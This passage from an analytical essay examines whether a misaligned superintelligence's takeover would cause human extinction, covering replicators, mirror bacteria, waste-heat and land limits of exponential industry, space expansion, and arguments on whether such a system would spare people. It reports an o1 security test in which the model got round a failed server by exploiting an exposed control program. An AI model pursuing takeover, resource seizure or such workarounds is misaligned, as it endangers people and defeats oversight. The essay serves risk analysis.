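Detecting replicators would help only if people could then stop them. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thought grey goo could wipe out the world ten times over before anyone had developed a global defence. Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, disagreed strongly, because existing sensors could already detect very small hot spots and governments could quickly launch more infrared telescopes. However, these tools could not remove the replicators. Freitas and Merkle later wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that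 effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

The 20-month estimate applies to replicators that limit their heat to avoid detection. A superintelligence that no longer cared whether people noticed could accept far more warming and finish in weeks, and the heat would kill people before the replicators reached them. The heat limit also doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's scenario, where the machines attack only people, because the world's 8.3 billion people make up less than 0.01% of the living matter in Freitas's calculation. Freitas gives good reasons to think that nothing could eat the biosphere both quickly and secretly, but they don't rule out a small, targeted attack.

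### Mirror life

An engineered organism might be dangerous without any new kind of machinery. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium*, which nobody has made yet, would reverse both.

In "Confronting risks of mirror life", published in *Science* in December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some of the scientists had earlier hoped to create mirror cells themselves. Living things recognise each other's molecules partly by shape, much as a right-handed glove fits only a right hand. The scientists' main worry is that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might therefore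 fail to detect or break down a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. They couldn't rule out fatal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

Biologists are less sure how well a mirror bacterium would survive outside a laboratory. Much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat would have the wrong handedness, although some nutrients have no handedness. Some immune defences might still work, but researchers disagree about how much protection they would give. They also disagree about how far to restrict work on single mirror molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" said that a complete mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and technical advances.

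Mirror life weakens one of the reasons to expect survivors. People on a remote island can escape a plague by keeping visitors out, but an organism that spread through soil, water and crops could reach them without visitors. However, "a substantial fraction" of species is much less than all of them, and people could try to protect themselves with sealed buildings, filters and new drugs. We have no measurements for estimating how many would succeed. Like any other germ, a mirror bacterium also has a drawback for a misaligned system, since it can kill people but can't do their work.

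### Whether the argument needs molecular machines

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that the dispute over diamond hardly matters, because larger replicators would have much the same effect. Its author admits to knowing little physics but points out that life has never tried much of the range of possible designs. Even if cells were already as good as tiny machines can get, people are made of cells, and people build nuclear power plants and chip factories. Since a gram of DNA can hold about 215 million gigabytes, an engineered species could carry the plans for these facilities in its genes. If that is impossible, self-replicating robot factories would still be enough.

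In the discussion, one reader proposed large living robots that AI systems would steer by remote control. Some small animals can double their numbers in one to three days, which seems to show that bodies can grow very quickly from simple food. Another reader, drawing on a remark by Davidson, objected that the robots would require much more than nature has shown to be possible. The animals that multiply this fast are about the size of a fruit fly, so builders would have to combine millions of them into something useful without overheating it, or give a fly abilities that no fly has ever had.

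Readers also disagreed about how fast robot factories could copy themselves. The essay relies on the estimate that a machine shop could do so in about five weeks. A sceptical reader guessed that a shop working alone would need about five years, or about fifty times as long, to copy most of its equipment, not counting electronics and some special steels. It would have to make every screw itself, while existing shops buy from the rest of the economy. The larger replicators "may as well" be molecular machines only if the five-week figure is about right. Binder's estimate, which is for a whole economy and not a single shop, is roughly a year.

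Molecular machines might not be as fast as their supporters hope. Binder thinks a microscopic economy that stored power overnight and sent it long distances would still take weeks to double, because its batteries and cables would have the same physical limits as ours. If it did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. That is much shorter than a year, but it is a limit based on energy alone, and nobody knows how to build these machines.

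The essay's title is right about whether a superintelligence could eventually replace people, but mostly wrong about how long it would take and how much people would see. One of titotal's readers made a similar distinction, writing that easy nanotechnology is central to the story in which everyone dies without warning, because it lets an AI system build its own computing hardware without a global supply chain. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky often says his case doesn't depend on nanotechnology. Both readers can be right, since his broader case doesn't require sudden deaths.

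Without molecular machines, a misaligned system would probably depend on people during the years it takes to build robot factories, and people would have far more chances to stop it than in Yudkowsky's scenario. Molecular machines are physically possible in some form, since cells are an example, but there is no good evidence about whether anyone could build ones that replace an industry, or how long a superintelligence would need to learn how. The case for extinction is stronger if it relies only on ordinary machines, whose numbers would grow more slowly.

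## What industrial growth would do to the planet

Enough ordinary machines could make the Earth unlivable, even without molecular machinery. Premise 5 is that industry would keep growing until it reached planetary limits. People's lives depend on two of those limits, heat and land, and industry would reach both after its energy use doubled about eight to eleven times from today's level.

### The Earth's heat balance

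The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface and over day and night, or about 120,000 terawatts in total. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts human energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts. Sunlight therefore heats the planet about 6,000 times as much as human energy use does.

Nearly all the energy that machines use turns into heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it to space, as with Freitas's replicators. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A small rise in temperature therefore gets rid of a good deal of extra heat. Balbi and Lingam use this law for a simple estimate of the warming:

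```
warming = T x ((1 + q)^(1/4) - 1)

T = present average temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C)
q = added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight

q = 0.01:  288 x (1.01^(1/4) - 1) = 0.7 °C
q = 0.10:  288 x (1.10^(1/4) - 1) = 6.9 °C
```

One percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs is 1.2 PW, about 60 times present energy use. Energy use would reach that level after six doublings, and ten percent (12 PW) after about nine. After twelve and a half doublings, machines would heat the Earth as much as the Sun does.

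The formula probably gives too little warming, because it assumes that the greenhouse effect stays the same. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) reports that climate models generally predict about 3 °C of warming when carbon dioxide doubles, with a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Doubling carbon dioxide traps a little under 4 watts per square metre. At that rate, machines that released heat equal to one percent of absorbed sunlight, or 2.4 watts per square metre, would warm the planet by nearly 2 °C instead of 0.7 °C. Industry would then reach any given temperature more than one doubling of its heat output sooner.

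Researchers have worried about waste heat for decades, mostly because of ordinary economic growth. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that human heat production could rival the Sun's within two hundred years. *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* (Kümmel, 2024) puts the "heat barrier", where waste heat alone would probably start to change the climate, at about 0.3 PW. Energy use would reach that level after four more doublings, though by the formula the waste heat would warm the planet by only 0.2 °C. Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grew by about one percent a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within 1,000 years of the start of that growth. An industry that doubled every year would reach that point about a decade after passing today's level of energy use.

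Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, object that an economy can grow without using more energy. Between 1965 and 2020, the world's output per unit of energy rose by about 1.2 percent a year. If that continued and the population stopped growing, incomes could rise by 1.2 percent a year with no increase in energy use. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of waste heat from the human economy, but it is a much weaker objection when an industry doubles its mines and factories every year. Halving the energy each factory needs would then delay the limit by only one year. Binder also notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, so they have little room to improve.

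### How much heat people could survive

People cool themselves by sweating, which works badly in humid air. Physiologists therefore use the *wet-bulb temperature*, the lowest temperature that air can reach by evaporating water into it. The most-cited limit on human heat tolerance, from Sherwood and Huber, is six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that Sherwood and Huber expected some places to pass this limit every year after 5 to 7 °C of global warming. Later models suggest that parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf could occasionally pass it after 3 to 4 °C.

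The real limit may be lower. In the climate-chamber experiments described in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, people doing light activity could no longer keep their body temperature steady at wet-bulb temperatures of around 30 to 31 °C. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* puts the survival limit between 25.8 and 34.1 °C for young adults and between 21.9 and 33.7 °C for older ones, depending on conditions such as humidity and sun.

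But these limits apply to people without artificial cooling, and a region that passes them doesn't kill people elsewhere. For the planet as a whole, Balbi and Lingam consider three levels of warming. Their formula also gives the heat needed to reach each one:

| Warming | Expected effect | Added heat | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 10 PW | 9 |
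| 12 °C | Large regions too hot for people and most other mammals | 22 PW | 10 |
| 42 °C | Planet may start losing its water to space | 89 PW | 12 |

Even 12 °C of warming would leave some cool places, such as mountains and the land near the poles, where a few people might survive. But only two more doublings would bring the planet to the last row of the table, where the average temperature is 57 °C, so these places would protect less against extinction than they would if industry grew slowly.

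Most of the warming might also come in a single jump. *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing* (2016) describes a climate model with no stable climate at average temperatures between about 27 and 57 °C. Once the planet passed about 27 °C, it would keep warming until it reached about 57 °C. In this hot state, called a *moist greenhouse*, water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, where sunlight can break it apart and its hydrogen can escape into space.

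A *runaway greenhouse* would be worse. Very humid air blocks radiation from the ground, so the planet radiates only from a high layer whose temperature no longer depends on surface temperature. If more heat arrives than this layer can lose, the surface keeps warming to about 1,100 °C and all the oceans evaporate. Goldblatt and Watson think carbon dioxide alone is very unlikely to cause this, because it warms the surface without increasing the total heat the Earth has to radiate. Waste heat does increase that total, and *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a study of planets heated internally by tides, treats such internal heat as equivalent to absorbed starlight.

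*The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* puts the most that a planet like Earth could radiate at 280 to 310 watts per square metre, and *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites a calculation of 276. Since the Earth already absorbs 240, machines would have to add 36 to 70 watts per square metre to reach this limit. That is 18 to 36 PW, or about ten to eleven doublings.

These calculations treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. Leconte, Forget and colleagues used a three-dimensional model in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) and found that the runaway would start if sunlight became about 10 percent stronger. Dry air over the subtropics lets extra heat escape, which delays the runaway, but some land surfaces in the model still reached around 100 °C. In another model, described in *Habitability and Water Loss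 Limits on Eccentric Planets Orbiting Main Sequence Stars* (2020), the temperature rose sharply at 12.5 percent more sunlight, but thick clouds kept the climate stable up to 21 percent. Heat from machines might be more dangerous than extra sunlight, because clouds can't reflect it.

The models' estimates of the amount of heat differ by a factor of two, which is only one doubling. An industry that added heat every time it grew would probably make the whole Earth unlivable after nine to eleven doublings.

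The temperature would lag behind the heat output. Warming the top 100 metres of the oceans by 7 °C takes about 10^24 joules, which is nearly three years of heat at 12 PW. The air and the land would warm much sooner. An industry that doubled every year could therefore be several times too large by the time the oceans had warmed, and stopping it then might be too late.

A system could delay the warming by shading the Earth. Goldblatt and Watson describe a proposal to block 1.8 percent of sunlight with millions of small sunshades between the Earth and the Sun. Blocking ten percent would offset the first 12 PW of waste heat, but the next doubling of waste heat would require blocking another ten percent, and plants need the light. The system might have little reason of its own to shade the Earth, because machines can work on a planet that averages 57 °C, and Landauer's minimum energy for erasing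 a bit would be only 15 percent higher at that temperature.

### Energy sources that add heat

How much an industry heats the planet depends on where its energy comes from. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it is extra heat. Power that satellites collect in space and beam down is also extra heat. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because they use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway.

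Solar panels add some heat because they usually reflect less sunlight than the ground they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of sunlight they captured. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that making all land as dark as the ocean would add 5 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth. That is about 1.5 °C of warming by the simple formula and nearly 4 °C with more water vapour.

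At 12 PW, industry would burn the world's fossil fuel reserves in about a month. The 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium dissolved in the oceans could supply the same power for about a thousand years if machines could extract and use all of it. Fusion using deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in ordinary water, could supply that much power for tens of millions of years.

Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant yet, and Binder expects fission to be a poor choice for fast growth because the plants take a long time to build. He therefore focuses on solar power, which would threaten people mainly by taking land.

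### Running out of land

Binder's thin plastic panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre. Panels on all 149 million square kilometres of land would deliver about 6 PW, nearly 300 times present energy use. Energy use would reach that level after a little over eight doublings. The true output would be somewhat lower, because Binder assumes a sunny site and the land area includes Antarctica. Covering the oceans too would raise the total to about 20 PW, and growth beyond that would need more efficient panels or another energy source.

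Materials might run short before land did. Covering all the land with Binder's design would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, over three times known resources, unless aluminium replaced much of the copper.

If panels did cover all the land, people would lose their farms, forests and grazing land. They would have to live on seafood, stored food and whatever they could grow indoors with electricity that the system controlled. Some might survive for a while at sea. People would also have little time to react, because when half the land was still free, the panels would be only one doubling from covering it all.

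The table applies Binder's rough doubling times of two years (with solar power at today's costs), one year (with existing methods) and two weeks (if energy were the only limit). It starts when automated industry already uses as much energy as people do now:

| Level reached | Power | Doublings | Doubling in 2 years | In 1 year | In 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1.2 PW | 5.9 | 12 years | 6 years | 12 weeks |
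| Solar panels on all land | 6 PW | 8.2 | 16 years | 8 years | 16 weeks |
| 10% of absorbed sunlight | 12 PW | 9.2 | 18 years | 9 years | 18 weeks |
| All absorbed sunlight | 120 PW | 12.5 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 25 weeks |

An industry that started at a thousandth of today's energy use would need ten more doublings to reach the first row. That would add twenty years at the slowest rate and twenty weeks at the fastest.

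The two-week column is the least believable because nobody has shown how the rest of industry could keep up with the panels. The other two columns require much less new technology, but they assume that nothing stops the growth for eight to eighteen years. People would see the panels spreading long before they covered the farms, but whether they could still act would depend on how much control the system had already taken.

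### Boiling the oceans

In the story of Sable, fusion generators multiply until the oceans boil. The energy needed is easy to estimate:

```
mass of the oceans       1.4 x 10^21 kilograms
warming water to 100 °C  0.4 megajoules per kilogram
turning it into steam    2.3 megajoules per kilogram
total                    about 4 x 10^27 joules

4 x 10^27 joules / 1.2 x 10^17 watts = about 1,000 years
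```

All the sunlight the Earth absorbs would take about a thousand years to boil the oceans, even if none of the heat escaped. Steam would add to the air pressure and raise the boiling point, and Goldblatt and Watson explain that some liquid water would remain until the surface reached 374 °C. Accounting for this changes the estimate only slightly.

Boiling the oceans within a year would take about 10^20 watts, a thousand times as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Industry's power use would have to double more than 22 times to reach that level, compared with about nine to eleven times to make the planet unlivable. Fusion is the most plausible energy source, because the deuterium in seawater could supply several thousand times as much energy as needed, while the uranium in seawater could supply only about a tenth.

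A runaway greenhouse effect could also evaporate the oceans with much less power, but slowly. If the Earth took in 10 watts per square metre more than it could radiate, the oceans would take about 25,000 years to evaporate.

If Sable's generators started at today's human energy use and doubled every hour, they would release enough heat to warm the whole atmosphere by 12 °C after about 19 hours, and enough to boil the oceans after about 35 hours. Boiling the oceans is therefore physically possible, but even at this speed it would play no part in killing people, and extinction would require less industry.

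### The energy in living things

Yudkowsky once wrote that an AI might use the atoms in people's bodies for something else. As a source of energy, though, living things are hardly worth collecting. They contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and plants store about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture:

```
5.5 x 10^14 kilograms x 3.8 x 10^7 joules = 2.1 x 10^22 joules
2.1 x 10^22 joules / 1.2 x 10^17 watts    = about 2 days
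```

Burning every plant, animal and microbe would release only as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in two days. The bodies of all 8.3 billion people would release about as much as it absorbs in half a minute.

Human bodies wouldn't be much use as raw material either, because coal would be a much easier source of carbon. Covering all the land with solar panels would take about 22 billion tonnes of carbon, just over two percent of what the world's fossil fuel reserves contain.

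A solar-powered industry could get far more energy from the land under living things than from their bodies. Land plants store energy at a rate of about 70 terawatts, while solar panels covering all the land would deliver 6,000. An industry that wanted more energy would therefore have a reason to replace a forest or a field with panels, even if it had no use for the wood or the crops. Farmers have cleared land for a similar reason, and most of the animals that died as a result died because they lived on land the farmers wanted.

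### Building in space

If heat and land limit industry on Earth, a system could move to space, which has far more sunlight and room. Abbot and Malani point out that moving power generation or industry off the planet would avoid the waste-heat limit. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed a much larger project in which machines would take Mercury apart and use the material to build solar collectors around the Sun. Power from the first collectors would help the machines dismantle the rest of the planet.

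The energy needed to take Mercury apart supports the idea that the largest industry would have to be in space. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) gives Mercury's mass as 330 exatonnes, or 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms. Pulling that mass apart against its own gravity would require about 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in about 80 minutes, but the Earth would need about 460,000 years to absorb that much sunlight. To take Mercury apart in ten years, energy use would have to double 28 times from today's level, and an industry on Earth would pass every heat limit by the twelfth or thirteenth doubling.

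Dismantling smaller bodies first would be easier. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) estimates that taking apart the asteroid 16 Psyche would require less energy than the Sun emits in a thousandth of a second, and that moving the material to new orbits would require a few more seconds of the Sun's output.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) warns that heat is hard to get rid of in space. There is no air or water to carry it away, so a data centre that used gigawatts would need radiators covering several square kilometres. Rocket launches would also release heat on Earth before the equipment they carried had saved any. The radiators are a real engineering problem, but the heat from the launches looks minor. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules. Even if rockets used ten times that, launching a million tonnes would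 take less energy than humanity now uses in half a day.

The panels would soon generate as much energy as it took to launch them. A kilogram of Binder's film covers ten square metres, and at 25 percent efficiency it would produce about 3.4 kilowatts in constant sunlight. It could generate even the 630 megajoules used by the rocket in about two days. Supports, cables and radiation protection would make a real system heavier, but it might still generate its launch energy within weeks.

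A system could therefore start moving into space long before the Earth became too hot, but it would have to build the first mines, factories and rockets here. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, a base on the Moon comes first and makes fuel for the spacecraft that go on to Mercury. Nobody has built a factory on the Moon that can copy itself, and until one exists, industry in space would need parts from Earth.

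The damage to the Earth during this stage would depend on how much industry the system launches into space. A small factory could leave early but would have to double many times to catch up with industry on Earth. If it began with a thousandth of today's energy use, it would need ten doublings to match today's level. A system trying to expand quickly might therefore keep building on Earth and launch something much larger. At equal growth rates, each extra doubling on Earth replaces about one doubling in space. Growing through nine doublings on Earth instead of six would shorten the growth in space by about three years if industry doubled every year, but by only six weeks if it doubled every two weeks.

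The heat and land limits therefore give a system a reason to expand into space, but not to stop building on Earth before it reaches them. Building in space could also change conditions on Earth. Solar collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth is could block its light, and the planet would freeze if they surrounded the Sun without leaving a gap. Collectors further out than the Earth could warm it instead. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* points out that the waste heat from a shell of machinery around the Sun would act like a greenhouse for the whole inner Solar System.

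## Whether such a system would leave people alive

A system able to freeze the Earth, overheat it or cover it with solar panels could also leave people somewhere to live. Premise 6 is that nothing in its aims or surroundings would make it do so. If the system has taken over and its industry is growing towards the planet's limits, whether people die depends on its aims. Researchers who agree that the takeover itself would be a disaster disagree widely about whether people would survive it.

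### What an indifferent system would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares concludes that a system indifferent to people would kill them, partly for resources. Critics object that living things hold very little energy compared with the Sun, so the system wouldn't bother with them. Soares replies that it could take both, and that living things are worth burning whenever they yield more energy than it takes to collect them. He recalls that the living matter on a square metre holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that area. That is roughly right for land, though solar panels there would soon deliver more. Soares adds that if the system enclosed the Sun in collectors, the Earth would freeze anyway.

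His other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it. A commenter disagreed, arguing that even several superintelligent guards for each person would take little of the system's resources. On today's chips, one guard for every person alive would need 5.6 terawatts, about one part in 70 trillion of the Sun's output. The system could also take away people's chips and chip plants. Fear of rivals is therefore a better reason for killing people early, while the system is still weak, than after its industry has grown.

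### Why a low price does not produce a gift

Some optimists argue that the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. Yudkowsky answers them in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) He imagines a system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, and asks what it would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight:

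```
share of sunlight = (Earth's radius)^2 / (4 x (distance to the Sun)^2)
                  = (6.4 x 10^6)^2 / (4 x (1.5 x 10^11)^2)
                  = 4.5 x 10^-10
```

The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault can easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Even if he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, it would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more things than that he could buy.

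Yudkowsky argues only that a superintelligence would not spare people just because doing so took few resources; it would also have to care about them. He does not try to show that it wouldn't care. If it did, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter, because human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or roughly 800 gigawatts in all, which is a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

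The argument also assumes that the system wants all the sunlight, which is part of premise 5. Yudkowsky's evidence is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The testers asked o1 to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the server had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control program that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the server with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky argues that companies teach models not to give up by training them to solve hard problems. He adds that if a company built a superintelligence that was content with one solar panel in the woods, it would consider that system a failure and build another.

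The test is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but weaker evidence that it can produce unlimited ambition, because o1 could fully achieve its goal by obtaining a single piece of text. Yudkowsky makes a better case for unlimited ambition. He argues that if training gives a system a hundred different desires, more energy will probably always help to satisfy at least one of them, and that one such desire is enough to make the system keep seeking more.

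### Why trade might not protect people

People might hope to pay for their sunlight. Economists have known since David Ricardo, two centuries ago, that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. This is the law of *comparative advantage*. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
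| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours needed without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours needed with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries save time, although Freedonia is faster at both jobs.

But the law of comparative advantage shows only that Freedonia would do better by trading with the Sylvanians than by leaving them alone, not that it would do worse by killing them and taking their land. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland for each person. Covered with Binder's panels, that land would deliver 80 kilowatts, enough to run about 118 brain-equivalents on today's chips. A self-interested system would prefer the worker to the land only if the person's work were worth more than that of 118 artificial minds, minus the cost of the panels and chips. Horses were in this position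 when cars arrived. They could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay, and their numbers fell sharply. Soares points out that the remaining horses are alive because some people like them.

Supporters of the trade argument accept part of this. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who concedes that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing those owners or limiting how much energy AI uses. His expectation is reasonable while governments have power, but they would lose it in a takeover. Econlib, an economics website, adds that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains from trade.

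Thompson (2025) is more hopeful. In his economic model, even a greedy superintelligence does not take everything, under conditions he considers surprisingly weak. If there are several superintelligences and people can flee from one to another, each has to treat people well enough to keep them. A single superintelligence that rules everyone gains from what people produce, so it has reason not to ruin them, like a king who expects to tax his farmers for decades. If the system cares only about the near future, people can refuse to produce more unless it pays them.

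All three mechanisms require people to produce something the system wants, so they apply while it still needs power-station workers and chip engineers. Once machines do all the work, the fields in the comparison would produce more without the farmers, and threatening to stop working would give people no leverage.

People often make the same point by saying that we don't trade with ants. The usual reply is that we would if we could, because ants could clean pipes or stay out of kitchens in exchange for sugar, but they can't understand an offer. People could understand a superintelligence's offer. That makes a bargain possible, but the system would still have to prefer the bargain to taking the land.

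### What sparing people would cost

In a reply to Soares, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent rather than 99. He complained that Soares hadn't given numbers, and guessed that killing everyone would gain a system between a trillionth and a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100. People spend far more than that on wild animals, fictional characters and gods they don't believe in, so even a very slight concern for people could outweigh the gain from killing them.

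Sparing people would hinder the system mainly by delaying its expansion. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at the nonprofit Redwood Research, also thinks that keeping people alive would probably cause a delay of less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources within the system's reach.

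A rough calculation supports him. The universe is expanding, so galaxies beyond a certain distance are already impossible to reach, and more of them pass out of reach every year. For spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light, the limit is now about 16 billion light-years away, and each year of delay brings it about one light-year closer:

```
share lost = 3 x delay in years / 16,000,000,000

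one month  = about 1 part in 64 billion
one year   = about 1 part in 5 billion
```

The 3 is there because volume grows as the cube of distance.

The delay also depends on the industry's doubling time. If industry doubled every year, moving it into space early enough to keep the planet cool would cause a delay of about three years. That is much longer than Christiano's month, but the system would still lose only about one part in 1.8 billion of what it could otherwise have. A sceptic could answer that even a year's delay puts a few galaxies permanently out of reach. Whether that matters depends on whether the system compares the loss with everything else it can have or with the little value it places on people.

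A system that cared only slightly about people might not save the Earth. Greenblatt suggests that it could boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. Shelters would need a lot of energy at first. If growing crops under lamps turned one percent of the electricity into food, feeding everyone would take about 83 terawatts, four times present human energy use. The system could supply that after two more doublings of industry. People living this way would have lost nearly everything, but humanity wouldn't be extinct.

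### Whether it would care at all

The disagreement is therefore about whether the system would care about people even slightly. Yudkowsky argued that a mind with a hundred desires would always want more if just one of them could never be satisfied. Christiano also expects AI systems to have messy preferences, but he thinks this makes it more likely that at least one of them concerns people. People would have created the system and dealt with it throughout its training, so they would hardly be an arbitrary thing for it to care about. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it wouldn't care about them at all.

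*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a more specific reason. Developers train language models on human writing, which might leave a system with roughly the concern that people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want to create such a civilisation, but few would let an existing one die out if saving it took very little. A system that was similarly reluctant to harm whoever already exists would protect people even if it didn't especially like them. This also answers the comparison with Arnault, because the system would be sparing people for the specific reason that they already exist, not picking them at random from billions of possible purchases.

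Soares accepts that a superintelligence might well care a little about something *like* people, but he worries that it would then make something it liked better. He compares such a system to conservationists who, given enough power, might redesign wild animals so that they no longer suffered. A system that valued human approval might replace people with simulated ones that constantly praised it, which he counts as killing people. He thinks that giving an AI even a slight concern of the right kind is almost as hard as the whole problem of making it safe.

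This is a serious objection to relying on a system's fondness for people, but it applies less to a system that cares about what existing people want, since most of them don't want to be replaced. Soares doubts that even humans care much in this way. He also told Christiano that he hadn't thought much about these questions and had only meant to explain why a *completely* indifferent system would kill people.

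The system might also spare people because somebody else wanted it to. Greenblatt suggests that aliens it met later might reward it for having kept people alive. Greenblatt also suggests that it might take account of what distant civilisations wanted without ever contacting them. Soares considers at least one version of this second idea "mumbojumbo".

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt turns these considerations into probabilities, all of which assume that a misaligned takeover has happened. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the system would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, for its own reasons or because of others. He gives about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. There is also perhaps a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, which would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15:

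```
slight motive only           0.85 x 0.80 = 0.68
allowing for stronger ones   0.85 x 0.85 = 0.72
```

In the remaining 28 percent of cases, industrial growth would kill most people. He rounds this down to 25 percent because some systems might not aim to expand quickly. He then puts the chance that industrial growth kills everyone at 15 percent, without explaining how he gets there from 25 percent.

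He adds two other causes of death. A system might actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and it might kill many of them while taking over:

| Cause | Effect short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |

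The chances in the first two rows of the middle column include the cases in which everyone dies. The last row applies only if industrial growth hasn't already caused extinction.

Adding up the last column gives 24 percent. Treating the causes as independent gives 22 percent, and Greenblatt says about 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die:

```
expected deaths = 0.25 x 100% + 0.75 x 35% = 51%
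```

He expects about half of all people to die after a takeover, but thinks the chance of extinction is only about 25%. By extinction he means that everyone dies within 300 years because of the takeover.

These numbers are subjective estimates. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. One commenter accepted much of his reasoning but couldn't put the chance of even slight concern above 10 to 15 percent. The commenter gave 1 percent to preferences left over from training, 1 percent to deals with human civilisations elsewhere, and most of the rest to aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 15 percent, while keeping his other ratios the same, raises the estimated chance of extinction from about 25 percent to nearly 60 percent.

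One person's estimates can change nearly as much. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, then at about a third after thinking about it a bit more, and later at 20 percent.

### When slight concern is not enough

Greenblatt's argument works only if the system is patient. A system that values resources equally whenever it gets them loses almost nothing from a month's delay, but most people prefer to have things sooner. An investor who demands a return of 5 percent a year treats a month's delay as a loss of about 0.4 percent, which is more than two hundred million times the loss of one part in 64 billion. A system that impatient might let people die unless it cared about them a good deal. Greenblatt replies that impatient systems would also be less interested in taking over, since takeovers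 take time, and more willing to make deals with people. That makes a takeover by such a system less likely, but it doesn't help people if one happens anyway.

Competition can make delay just as damaging to a system. Christiano thinks conflict among powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. Suppose two systems have equal amounts of industry, and one pauses for a month to move people to safety. If industry doubles every year, its rival will be only 6 percent larger by the end of the month. If it doubles every two weeks, the rival will be more than four times as large, and could win a war. So although rapid growth lets a single system spare people with little sacrifice, it makes sparing them very risky for a system with a rival.

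The systems could avoid the race by agreeing to spare people, so that neither fell behind. Commenters on Soares's post disagreed about how easily AI systems would cooperate, and one pointed out that they could just as easily agree to divide the Earth between themselves and leave people out. The European colonial powers fought each other repeatedly and still conquered most of the world. Soares doesn't expect a long contest because he thinks one system is likely to gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the danger from a race mostly disappears, but his argument about indifference still applies.

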